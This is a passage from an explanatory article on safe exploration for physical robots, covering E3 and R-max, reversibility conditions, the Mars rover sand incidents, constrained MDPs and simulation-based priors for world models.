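# Safe Exploration in Physical Robots: Simulation, Demonstrations and Safety Penalties

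## Why a robot cannot try every action in every state

Safe exploration is the branch of reinforcement learning concerned with the harm a machine can do while it is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards actions that score well. A bad trial in a video game uses a little computing time. On a physical robot, every trial runs in real time and wears the gears, and some trials break the machine or injure someone. The robot still has to try things, because its designers seldom know exactly how it will respond to its own motors.

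Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, describe experience on a physical system as tedious to obtain, expensive and often hard to reproduce. For example, a robot arm that returns table tennis balls cannot start two trials from exactly the same situation. Engineers therefore try to do much of the learning in simulation or from recordings of a human operator, and they restrict what the robot may attempt once it moves for real. Some reinforcement learning algorithms explore an unknown system methodically and provably end up with good behaviour. The reasons they do not suit a robot also explain most of the methods that engineers use instead.

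### States, actions and models

An inverted pendulum is a very simple robot. It consists of a rod fixed to the shaft of an electric motor, which has to swing the rod upright and balance it there. The robot's *state* is its situation at one moment, described here by two numbers, the rod's angle and the speed at which it turns. An *action* is a command to the motor, here one of three torques (full left, none, full right), and the robot chooses one 20 times a second. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, such as 1 if the rod is close to upright and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects a large total reward. Running a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a *rollout*.

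The Markov decision process, or MDP, puts this description into mathematical form. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six items (S, A, T, H, D, R): the states S, the actions A, the transition probabilities T, the number of steps H after which a trial ends, the distribution D of starting states, and the reward function R. For each state s and action a, T gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in each possible next state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Real robots satisfy this assumption only roughly, and their sensors rarely show the full state. Abbeel and Ng say that T is usually the hardest of the six items to specify. The states and actions are physical properties of the machine and the task fixes the reward, but the transition probabilities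 must often come from data.

A *dynamics model* is a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A *simulator* is a dynamics model that a programmer writes by hand from masses, lengths, friction and gravity. A *world model* is a dynamics model that a program has learned from data, often together with predictions of reward and long-run value. Engineers can train a policy or test a plan inside it. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real robot does. Each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, and Kober and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate into substantially different behaviour, at least in highly dynamic tasks.

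Another weakness of learned models is that they are reliable only where they have data. The *coverage* of a data set is the set of states and actions for which it contains enough data to make the model accurate. Outside it there is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Gusts of wind, by contrast, remain unpredictable however many the robot has recorded. An *exploration policy* deliberately visits states whose consequences are still poorly known, while an *exploitation policy* does the task as well as the current model allows.

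### Known and unknown states: E3 and R-max

Dividing the pendulum's angle into 10 bins and its speed into 10 bins gives 100 states, and with three torques there are 300 state-action pairs. Each angle bin spans 36 degrees, so the same torque applied in the same state can lead to different neighbouring states. The robot therefore has to try each pair many times to estimate the probability of each outcome.

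A robot that chooses torques at random would eventually return to a given state, but this can take a very long time. In a chain of states where one action leads a step forward and every other action leads back to the start, the number of random attempts needed to reach the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E3, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit, the first algorithm proven to avoid this exponential growth in general MDPs. E3 starts with no known states. Whenever the robot is in an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there and records the reward and the next state, a process the paper calls balanced wandering. Once the robot has tried every action in a state a fixed number of times, the state counts as known, because its estimated probabilities are then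 very likely close to the true ones. Since the number of states is finite, wandering cannot continue for long without making some state known.

When the robot reaches a known state, the program stops wandering and plans. It builds a reduced MDP from the known states plus one extra state that stands for everything unknown. Every transition out of the known region leads to the extra state, which has no way out. The program then computes two policies. The exploitation policy maximizes reward when the known states keep their real rewards and the extra state gives none. The exploration policy maximizes reward when the extra state gives the maximum reward and all others give zero, so it leaves the known region quickly. If the exploitation policy has nearly as high an expected reward as the best policy for the whole system, the robot runs it. Otherwise it runs the exploration policy.

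If the best policy for the whole system earns α more reward than any policy that stays inside the known region, the surplus must come from rollouts that leave the region. No rollout can earn more than some maximum G, so those rollouts must have a total probability of at least α/G, and the planner can find a policy that leaves the region with at least that probability. Each round of planning therefore yields either near-optimal reward or at least this probability of collecting new data, and known states stay known. Kearns and Singh use this to prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot comes within ε of the best achievable reward after a number of actions that is polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ, the maximum reward and the time T that a good policy needs to get close to its long-run average reward. This means the number of actions grows like a fixed power of these quantities,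 not exponentially.

The basic version of E3 needs the best achievable reward as an input to determine when exploitation is good enough. Kearns and Singh remove that requirement by letting the robot explore whenever it has a fair chance of reaching an unknown state. As they note, the robot then explores every state it can reach in reasonable time before it exploits at all. For practical use, they suggest a gentler mixture of exploration and exploitation.

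*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) obtains the same kind of guarantee with a simpler algorithm. The program starts by assuming that every action in every state earns the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues forever. The robot computes the best policy for this model and follows it. Unknown state-action pairs have the highest value in the model, so the best plan tends to head for them without a separate exploration policy. Once the robot has tried a pair often enough, the program replaces the imaginary transition with the frequencies it has observed and plans again. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that each plan either earns within α of the optimum or reaches an unknown pair with probability at least α/Rmax. Programmers had used this "optimism in the face of uncertainty" as a rule of thumb for years, and *R-max* justified it formally.

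### The harm done on the way

Suppose the pendulum has a metal stop on one side, and the rod bends if it strikes the stop at speed. In the R-max model, the pair "close to the stop, turning fast, full torque towards it" begins with the maximum reward, so the best plan may well lead there eventually. After the first impact, the program records the poor reward, but it keeps the imaginary transition until the robot has made the full number of tries, so the plan can send the rod into the stop again. Balanced wandering in E3 can also repeat the impact, because it picks the torque with the fewest tries, whatever happened on the earlier ones.

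Epsilon-greedy exploration takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one otherwise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) criticizes both this method and R-max because they "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". On a hovering helicopter, epsilon-greedy exploration may cause constant crashes, according to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014). *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) adds that random exploration can select the same unsafe actions repeatedly, and names robotics as a field where this matters. Attaching a large negative reward to a crash helps once the program can predict the crash, but a robot that learns every entry of its table by experience has to crash before it learns about the penalty.

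A robot can break while running an algorithm that is proven to reach near-optimal behaviour, largely because the proof assumes ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. In an ergodic system, every mistake can be undone and the robot loses only time. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, and they write that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

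Kearns and Singh extend their result to systems with dead-end states, but then they guarantee only a policy that is near-optimal from the robot's current state. A policy for a pendulum with a bent rod can meet that standard, because it is compared only with other policies for a bent rod. When performance is measured as average reward over a long run, early losses also matter little, because later gains outweigh what Kearns and Singh call "youthful mistakes".

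In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider a learner that is certain to become optimal eventually in any environment a computer could describe. They prove that if the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then for every event one can name, the learner will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. One such event is the learner's own destruction, so the learner ends up destroyed or incapacitated. An engineer training one robot arm for one task can ask for far less than optimality in every conceivable environment, so the theorem does not predict what will happen to robot arms. It does suggest that the problem comes from the requirement to try everything, and that a cleverer algorithm for doing so would not solve it. Cohen and colleagues therefore weaken the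 requirement. Their own agent leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to match the mentor's performance.

Other researchers have kept the systematic search but added a way for the robot to get back. Moldovan and Abbeel allow only policies that let the system return to its home state with a chosen probability, whenever the experiment stops. Deciding whether such policies exist is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known, so they impose a stricter condition that a computer can check. They tested this on grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells, including a Martian terrain. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (2021) extends E3 with a third policy for escaping danger. Its guarantee requires tight bounds on the true dynamics and a limit on how long the system takes to get from one state to another, which is also a form of recoverability. Both approaches therefore depend on information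 about states the robot has not yet visited.

### Counting the visits

Even if nothing could break, a robot can have too many state-action pairs to try them all. The pendulum has 300, and at 20 actions a second the robot could in principle visit each once in 15 seconds. For an arm with seven joints, seven angles and seven speeds with the same 10 bins each give 10¹⁴ states, and three torques for each of seven motors give 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. That makes about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and visiting each once at the same rate would take about 350 million years.

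| | Pendulum | Seven-joint arm |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 2 | 14 |
| States, at 10 bins per number | 100 | 10¹⁴ |
| Actions, at 3 torques per motor | 3 | 2,187 |
| State-action pairs | 300 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| One visit to each, at 20 actions a second | 15 seconds | 350 million years |

The estimate is too low. It leaves out the object the arm is supposed to pick up, and a joint angle known only to within 36 degrees is useless for most tasks. Halving the width of the bins would multiply the number of states by 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

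A single try of each pair is also far too few for the R-max guarantee. The proof requires at least (4NTRmax/ε)³ tries per pair, where N is the number of states. For the pendulum, with T set to 20 steps (one second), a maximum reward of 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 80,000³, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ tries for each of the 300 pairs. Completing them would take some 240 million years. Nobody proposes to run the algorithm with that number. Kearns and Singh call their own bounds "far too large" to claim immediate practical relevance, and expect a working implementation to do considerably better. Brafman and Tennenholtz are more doubtful about the guarantee itself. They point out that the number of states is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so a running time polynomial in the number of states is little reassurance.

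Later theory gives a much tighter bound. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about SAH³/ε² trials suffice, where S and A are now the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in a trial and ε is the permitted shortfall in total reward per trial. For one-second trials of the pendulum and a shortfall of 2 out of a possible 20, the formula gives 600,000 trials, or about a week of swinging. This figure is somewhat pessimistic for a pendulum because the proof also allows the dynamics to change from step to step. The same formula gives about 14 trillion years for the arm.

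Up to logarithmic factors, this result matches a lower bound on the number of trials that any algorithm needs in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues note that even a learner that could place the system in any state at will would need a number of trials of the same order of magnitude. As long as each cell of the table must be learned separately, the number of trials grows with the number of cells.

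### What a generalising model saves, and the risk that remains

In practice, no engineer would fill in a table with an entry for every action in every state. Gravity affects a robot arm almost identically at 41 and 42 degrees, so a model whose parameters apply to many states at once can use data from one angle to predict what happens at the other. Theorists draw the same conclusion. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduces the amount of data that one class of table-based algorithms needs, and names a compact representation of the MDP as the way to reduce it further.

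Some later versions of E3 generalise across states. The version in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* applies where each variable depends on only a few others. Its running time is polynomial in the number of model parameters, which is generally exponentially smaller than the number of states. Kakade, Kearns and Langford assume a measure of distance between states, such that data from a neighbourhood of close states yield an accurate local model. The time their algorithm needs depends on how many neighbourhoods it takes to cover the state space, rather than directly on the number of states.

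Abbeel and Ng analyse a form of dynamics in which the saving can be very large. They assume that the next state is A·φ(x) + B·u plus noise, where x is the current state, u is the motor command, φ is a fixed and possibly nonlinear transformation that the designer supplies, and A and B are tables of unknown numbers. If the seven-joint arm obeyed such a law, A would have 14 × 14 entries and B would have 14 × 7, which makes 294 unknowns in place of 2.2 × 10¹⁷ pairs. That is about as many unknowns as the pendulum had cells. To get this saving, however, someone has to find a φ for which the law holds.

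Nor does the model have to be right everywhere. Abbeel and Ng state a version of what the field calls the Simulation Lemma. Suppose that the model's transition probabilities are within ε of the truth on some set of state-action pairs, and that a given policy stays inside this set for a whole trial with probability at least 1 − η. Then the total reward that the model predicts for the policy differs from the real one by at most

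H²·ε·Rmax + η·H·Rmax.

With trials of 20 steps, a maximum reward of 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, the error is at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, out of a possible total reward of about 20. A robot that stays within a narrow band of states needs good data only about that band. The figure of 350 million years therefore rules out exhaustive exploration, but not robot learning in general.

The danger lies in the trials covered by the second term of the formula, those in which the robot leaves the set of well-modelled state-action pairs. The term counts each of these trials as a loss of at most one trial's full reward, so wrecking the arm counts as no worse than a failed attempt that does no damage. A model that generalises still makes predictions outside this set, but they rely on the assumption that unvisited states resemble visited ones. That assumption tends to fail where the dynamics change abruptly.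 For example, a smooth curve fitted to gentle swings of the pendulum does not predict the impact with the metal stop.

Yet the robot needs such predictions. Moldovan and Abbeel say that being able to learn about state-action pairs before visiting them is critical for safety, and only generalisation makes this possible. But generalisation cannot provide certainty. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that a learner cannot completely avoid undesirable consequences without some prior knowledge of its environment. That knowledge has to come from outside the robot's trials, for instance from physics or from a person who already knows how to operate the machine.

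Even a person with that knowledge can crash a robot. Abbeel and Ng, who worked on autonomous helicopter flight at Stanford University, report their project's first crash in a footnote. A human pilot, not a learning algorithm, was exploring the boundaries of the flight envelope, the range of manoeuvres that the aircraft can withstand, by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges. This put excessive strain on the rotor head, which disintegrated in mid-air. The crash happened even though the pilot neither needed nor tried to visit every state. A description of the helicopter by position, orientation and speed would presumably have left out the strain on the rotor head, so a model of its motion could have been accurate up to the last moment without predicting the failure.

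Abbeel and Ng argue against running E3 on a helicopter, where aggressive exploration "may well result in a crash". They propose learning the dynamics from a teacher's demonstration and then running only exploitation policies. None of the many dozens of such policies they had flown when they wrote the paper had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot did.

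## Listing what can go wrong and setting limits for real trials

The pilot who destroyed a helicopter's rotor head stayed within the range of the control sticks. A tighter limit on stick movement might have saved the aircraft, but someone would first have had to think of the risk to the rotor head. Engineers therefore start preparing for real trials by listing every event that could harm the robot, the people near it or the objects around it. They mark the events that nobody could undo, and estimate the time, wear, human attention and resets that each of the others would involve. A reset means returning the robot and its surroundings to their starting condition. The engineers then set a limit for each event, in a form that a program can check while the robot moves.

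### Harm that cannot be undone

An irreversible event is easy to miss because the action that causes it may do no damage at the time. A rover can drive down a steep bank undamaged, and the problem appears only later, when it cannot climb out. Moldovan and Abbeel's return condition covers such cases. They call an exploration policy *δ-safe* if it meets the condition with probability at least δ, the safety level the engineer chooses. For a helicopter, a δ of 0.98 means at least a 98% chance of a safe landing whenever the operator ends the flight.

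They illustrate the condition with a grid of squares whose heights range from 1 to 5. A robot can drop any distance to a neighbouring square but can climb only one level at a time. The small map below uses the same rule and allows moves only between squares that share a side.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | home, height 3 | height 1 | height 2 |
| Lower row | height unknown | height 4 | height 3 |

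If the robot steps right from home, it drops two levels and cannot climb straight back. It can still return the long way, up through heights 2, 3 and 4 and across the unknown square, if that square's height is 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the height is 1, the square is a pit with no way out on either side. If all five heights are equally likely, the chance of getting home is 0.8, so a safety level of 0.9 forbids the first step and a level of 0.8 allows it. Moldovan and Abbeel also get 0.8 in an example of their own. In that example, the stricter condition that their program checks overestimates the chance of failure by a factor of two, so the program would reject some moves that the exact condition allows.

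The risk depends partly on how often the robot visits a square, so a fence around the dangerous squares would be simpler but not sufficient. If each crossing of a loose patch has a 1% chance of trapping a rover, the rover has a 90% chance of surviving ten crossings and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. A robot may also fail to get back even when every possible map has a return route, because the route may lead left on one map and up on another, and the robot may not be able to tell which map is true.

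Averaging the possible maps into a single model is riskier. In the average model of the grid above, each attempt to climb from the unknown square to home succeeds with probability 0.8, so three attempts would almost certainly be enough. But the real square has a fixed height, so a robot that fails once will fail every time.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, starting with height maps made from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. Without the return condition, it soon got stuck in a crater. With δ at 0.98, it covered more ground, and its uncertainty about the terrain fell by 7,680 units of entropy, compared with 3,214 for the unrestricted rover. With δ at 0.70, uncertainty fell by 35,975 units. Setting δ to 1.0 made safe exploration impossible. A rover using the averaged model did as badly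 as one with no safety condition, even with δ at 0.98.

With the condition at 0.98, planning each step took about six seconds of computing time, compared with less than two without it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation, but assumes that each action has a single, certain outcome, which is not true on sand.

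### Two rovers in soft sand

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004. People on Earth planned their drives, so neither rover was learning by trial and error, but both drove into terrain nobody had tested.

On 26 April 2005, the Mars rover Opportunity sank to its wheel rims in a sand ripple, although it had easily crossed dozens of similar ones. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars*, the team worked for nearly five weeks to free it, and the wheels turned enough to drive 192 metres before the rover advanced one metre. *Slip*, the share of commanded wheel travel that produces no movement, was about 99.5%.

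Afterwards, the drivers made the rover stop about every five metres to measure its slip. "It slows us down, but it's safer," one of them told SpaceRef. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) describes one such check that October, during a planned 45-metre drive with a slip limit of 40%. Slip had peaked at 2.5% on the previous drive, but it measured 44.5% after the first five-metre segment, so the rover stopped. Its front wheels had sunk four to five centimetres. Two Martian days later, the drivers backed it 5.3 metres onto firm rock.

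The limit applied to slip, which the rover could measure while it was still able to drive out. A rule against getting stuck would have triggered only when it was too late. The rover checked slip only at the end of each segment, so the reading overshot the limit. A limit therefore needs a margin for whatever happens between checks.

Spirit was less lucky and broke through a thin crust into loose sand in 2009. Arvidson (2010), in *A Dynamic Model for Assessing Rover Mobility*, put its slip at 95 to 98%, with four of the six wheels partly or almost completely buried. One wheel had already failed in 2006, and Arvidson, Bell and colleagues (2010), in *Spirit Mars Rover Mission*, blamed that failure for the high slip that led to the accident. Another wheel failed during the attempts to free the rover.

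In January 2010 NASA gave up on moving the rover Spirit, which was stuck in a dangerous position. NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Rover Spirit Starts a New Chapter* explains that the rover leaned south, away from the winter sun, and would probably have too little power to keep communicating through the winter. Its last message came on 22 March 2010.

The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity had the same design, and both got stuck in sand. Opportunity got out after five weeks, but Spirit never did. Whether an event can be reversed depends on how many wheels still work, what season it is and who is near enough to help. Engineers therefore have to label each event as reversible or irreversible under the conditions of the planned trials, and review the labels when a part fails.

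### What a real trial costs

Even harm that people can repair has costs. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, list time, energy, computation and human work among the costs of gathering data. For a robot that maps an area, they add the cost of each measurement and of travelling between measuring points. They define the best exploration policy as the one that yields the most accurate model for the least cost, and say that finding it is intractable in general. An engineer can at least include all of these costs in the estimate.

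Wear is easy to leave out because it builds up over many trials. By July 2010, Opportunity had used its grinding tool on 38 rocks, and Arvidson, Ashley and colleagues (2011) report in *Opportunity Mars Rover mission* that the grinding pads were down to 20 to 30% of their original thickness. Each rock had therefore worn away about 2% of that thickness. Other parts failed at particular moments. A steering motor failed less than two weeks before the rover got stuck in the ripple, and a failing shoulder joint later restricted the robot arm. When the current in one wheel motor spiked, the drivers rested the wheel or drove it back and forth to spread the lubricant. A penalty per trial can account for wear on the pads, but a sudden motor failure should be listed as a harmful event.

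A more recent experiment involved learning. Levy, Bouton and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Where It Matters*, trained a world model in simulation and then let ERNEST, a 75 kg rover with a movable suspension, correct the model while it tried to climb a 15-degree slope of artificial Martian soil. They tested two versions of the model, one trained without slopes and the other with slopes that were always firm. The rover reached the top by the fifth trial with the first version and by the third with the second. The failed trials ended with the rover trapped in its own ruts or outside the permitted area.

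Levy and colleagues also measured the energy the motors used up to the first successful climb, including failed attempts. In simulation, the version with no earlier experience of slopes used about 50 kilojoules on average. This is about 14 watt-hours, which costs almost nothing in a laboratory but matters on a planet where the rover has little energy to spare. Trial counts and motor energy don't include the labour of freeing a trapped rover and restoring the slope, which may well be the larger expense on Earth. If each trial takes two minutes and each reset takes eight, a hundred trials require 3 hours and 20 minutes of driving and more than 13 hours of a person's time for resets.

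### Three forms of limit

To turn the list into limits, an engineer assigns a *safety cost* c to each step of an *episode*, meaning one trial from start to finish. For example, c is 1 at a step where the robot collides with something and 0 otherwise. The limit can then take three forms:

- **An average:** the expected total of c over an episode is at most d.
- **A maximum probability:** the chance that c is above 0 at any step of the episode is at most p.
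- **A prohibition:** c is 0 at every step.

An average limit of 0.1 collisions per episode permits one collision every ten episodes, or ten collisions in one episode followed by 99 episodes with none. The table shows how an average limit of 0.1, a probability limit of 5% and a prohibition apply to four possible records of 100 episodes. It treats the frequencies in each record as the true probabilities, which is not possible in a real check.

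| Record of 100 episodes | Collisions per episode | Episodes with a collision | Average limit | Probability limit | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 episodes with 1 collision each | 0.1 | 10% | met | broken | broken |
| 4 episodes with 10 collisions each | 0.4 | 4% | broken | met | broken |
| 1 episode with 10 collisions | 0.1 | 1% | met | met | broken |
| No collisions | 0 | 0% | met | met | met |

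If a collision always ends the episode, it can happen only once, so the average number of collisions per episode equals the probability of one. The period the limit covers then matters more than whether it limits the average or the probability. A robot with a 10% chance of a collision in each episode has a 65% chance of at least one in ten episodes. If a collision would destroy the robot and the engineers accept a 1% risk over 100 episodes, the limit for a single episode has to be about 0.01%.

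The standard mathematical framework for an average limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or constrained MDP. It adds one or more safety costs to an ordinary MDP, each with its own limit, or *safety budget*. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within every budget:

maximize E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d.

When the transition probabilities are known and the states are few enough to list, linear programming can find this policy efficiently. The unknowns are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. The total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the problem is linear. Moldovan and Abbeel solved their Martian problem this way, replacing the budget with the stricter version of their return condition.

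The best policy in a constrained MDP may use its whole budget even when a safe alternative exists. Suppose that a fast way of moving an arm earns a reward of 10 and causes 0.5 collisions per episode, while a slow way earns 6 and causes none. With a budget of 0.1 collisions per episode, the best mixture uses the fast way in 20% of episodes. It averages a reward of 6.8 and exactly 0.1 collisions per episode.

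With a fixed penalty instead, the program always chooses the fast way if the engineer subtracts less than 8 from the reward for each collision, and always chooses the slow way if the engineer subtracts more. The budget lets the engineer set how many collisions are acceptable without guessing the penalty that would produce that number. A budget suits scratches and bumps but not injuries to people, because the program will use up whatever it is allowed.

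In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out that learning methods based on constrained MDPs are designed to produce a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during learning. Shinde and colleagues instead require a safety measure q to stay below a threshold at every step. They also require that the robot can reach each new state, and return from it to the initial safe set, without passing through an unsafe state.

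The robot does not know q in advance, so in practice the prohibition holds only with high probability. It also depends on the assumptions that the robot starts in a region where a safe action is always available, that it knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, and that q changes no faster than a known rate from one state to the next.

Opportunity's October drive shows how much that rate matters. If an engineer had assumed that slip changes by at most 5 percentage points per metre, a starting slip of 2.5% would have put the 40% limit at least 7.5 metres away, but the rover exceeded the limit in the first five-metre segment. A crust like the one that gave way under Spirit is worse still, because slip changes abruptly.

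Most robots need several forms of limit at once. For a rover learning to climb a laboratory slope, the finished list might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Event | Can people undo it? | Price | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips over and breaks its camera mast | No | The rest of the project | Stop whenever tilt exceeds 25 degrees |
| Digs itself in | Yes | 20 minutes' work for two people | At most 5% of episodes |
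| Bumps the padded side wall | Yes | A minute's inspection | Average of 0.1 per episode |
| Wears its wheel motors | No, but it builds up slowly | 0.05% of motor life per episode | 10% of motor life, or 200 episodes |

The tilt limit works only if the rover can still stop safely at 25 degrees. That takes a fallback policy or a safety filter, a program that replaces dangerous commands before they reach the motors.

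### Remedies for unsafe exploration

If there are only a few possible failures and the designers know them all, they can write a rule against each. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a helicopter that climbs automatically whenever it comes too close to the ground. According to the paper, such rules are probably not feasible when there are many ways to fail, as in a search-and-rescue operation. It lists six broader remedies.

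One remedy is to change the program's objective from maximizing average reward to optimizing the worst case, limiting the probability of a very bad result or penalizing variation in performance. This discourages rare disasters if the program can estimate how likely they are. Two other remedies reduce the amount of real exploration. An expert's demonstrations can give the robot a baseline policy from which it departs only slightly, and a simulator can reveal some of the dangers before the robot meets them. According to the paper, some real exploration will probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture every complex situation perfectly.

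*Bounded exploration* lets the robot act freely in a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, since a person or another program has time to rescue it. Under *trusted policy oversight*, the robot may go further if a policy the engineers already trust could recover from the result. The quadcopter may dive towards the ground as long as the trusted policy can pull out in time. This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's return condition, except that the robot must be able to return to safe flight rather than to a home state. It depends on a model that predicts the dive correctly.

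The remaining remedy is to ask a person before any risky action. A robot that acts 20 times a second cannot ask every time, so it must judge for itself which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits. Cohen and colleagues list several triggers that researchers have proposed for these requests, including a high probability of a very low reward and a current state unlike any known one. The second trigger would not have helped Opportunity, because the ripple where it got stuck resembled dozens of others.

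The person overseeing the robot also has to pay attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines accidents with self-driving cars in which human oversight was available. In one, the car would not stop until its driver overrode the system. The paper attributes the accidents mainly to people's lack of engagement with the safety feature, which had worked as designed.

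## Starting a world model from simulation

A simulated robot needs no attentive supervisor, because restarting it after a crash takes only computing time. Engineers can let it fail as often as they like before the first real trial, and train a world model on the recorded data. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran 4,096 copies of a simulated four-legged robot side by side and collected about 100 million steps of experience in seven hours on one graphics card. A real robot that acts 50 times a second would have to walk nonstop for 23 days to record as much, and the falls would probably break it.

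The simulator also stores the exact state of everything in it. A real arm that pushes a peg into a hole has only camera images and joint readings, so it is hard to measure how close each attempt came. In simulation, a program can look up the peg's position and compute a reward at every step. It can also estimate the *value* of each state, meaning the total reward a policy will collect from there on, with the weight on rewards multiplied by a factor γ, often 0.99, at each later step. Learning values on a real robot takes many complete attempts, including bad ones.

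All of this experience follows the simulator's physics, so a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without stripping a gear unless a programmer has modelled that kind of damage.

### Simulated data as a first guess

An early method for using a simulator extended PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control), an algorithm that fits a dynamics model to the trials so far, improves the policy inside the model, runs the policy on the robot and repeats. According to *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018), PILCO learned to swing up a pole on a moving cart with less than 20 seconds of experience. Its dynamics model is a *Gaussian process*, a curve-fitting method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Where there are no data, a Gaussian process returns a default prediction, usually zero. Cutler and How (2015), in *Efficient reinforcement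 learning for robots using informative simulated priors*, replaced that default with predictions learned from a simulator.

Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics*, write out the calculation for models of this type:

prediction(x) = M(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(D − M(X)).

Here x is a state-action pair and M(x) is the simulator's prediction for it. X contains the pairs the real robot has tried, D contains the changes it measured at those pairs, and M(X) contains the simulator's predictions for them. The vector k gives the similarity between x and each pair in X, and the matrix K gives the similarities among the pairs in X.

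Suppose the simulator predicts that full torque will speed up a pendulum by 2.0 radians per second, but the robot measures 1.6. After this single measurement, the program lowers its prediction by 0.4 for the same state and torque, and by 0.2 for a state-torque pair whose similarity to the measured one is 0.5. It changes its prediction for a very different pair by almost nothing, so far from any real data it still predicts nearly what the simulator does.

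For given similarity settings, the uncertainty depends only on where the real robot has been. The formula for it does not contain M, so the uncertainty is exactly the same with a bad simulator as with a good one. This is useful for safety because the uncertainty still shows which predictions rest on real measurements.

Cutler and How report that the simulated prior made PILCO learn faster and perform better by directing the policy search towards states the robot had not yet observed. Cutler (2015) tested the approach in his doctoral thesis on a propeller-driven pendulum and a drifting robotic car. According to *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (2019), algorithms such as PILCO can learn to control a pole on a cart in two to five trials when they use simulated priors. Fewer trials mean less wear, but a policy search directed towards unobserved states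 relies on the simulator in states where nobody has checked its predictions.

A bad prior can also waste trials. *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search* (2017) describes this effect in a related method that predicts the score of a whole policy. The program explores too much if the prior is too optimistic, because every real result looks mediocre by comparison. If the prior is too pessimistic, the first real results look so promising that the program hardly explores further.

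Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret consider the main limitation of Cutler and How's method to be that PILCO must first solve the task in the simulator. They add that such algorithms could at the time handle only simple systems, with at most 10 to 15 numbers for state and action combined. Their own version adjusts the simulator's parameters, such as the masses of the robot's parts, while it learns the correction. With this version, a damaged six-legged robot with 48 numbers in its state learned to walk in 16 to 30 seconds of real experience.

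### SimDist, from expert to real robot

A robot arm with three colour cameras, each 224 by 224 pixels, receives more than 450,000 numbers at every step. Simulation Distillation (SimDist) uses neural networks to handle observations of this size. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues start by training an expert policy in simulation with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the exact state as input. The expert for the four-legged robot needed about 490 million steps. Its reward rose when the robot kept to the commanded speed and fell when its body tilted or its joints used large torques. The team also saved the expert's value function and several weaker versions of the policy from earlier in training.

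Recordings of the expert alone would contain few mistakes, so the team added some. Each time a simulated robot restarted, there was a 50% chance that a weaker policy would control it. At irregular intervals, the program also added random disturbances to the actions, for up to a second at a time on the four-legged robot, and then let the policy try to recover. Undisturbed expert actions made up about 56% of the data for that robot and 36% for the arm. For every state, the program recorded the reward and the expert's value estimate.

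The team then trained the world model on these recordings. An *encoder* network compresses what the sensors show into a short list of 64 numbers. A dynamics network takes this list, a proposed sequence of actions and a summary of the last few steps, and predicts the lists for the steps to come. Two further networks predict reward and value from those lists, and a last one imitates the expert. Training makes the following sum as small as possible over all predicted steps:

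(error in next list)² + c₁(error in reward)² + c₂(error in value)² + c₃(difference from expert's action)².

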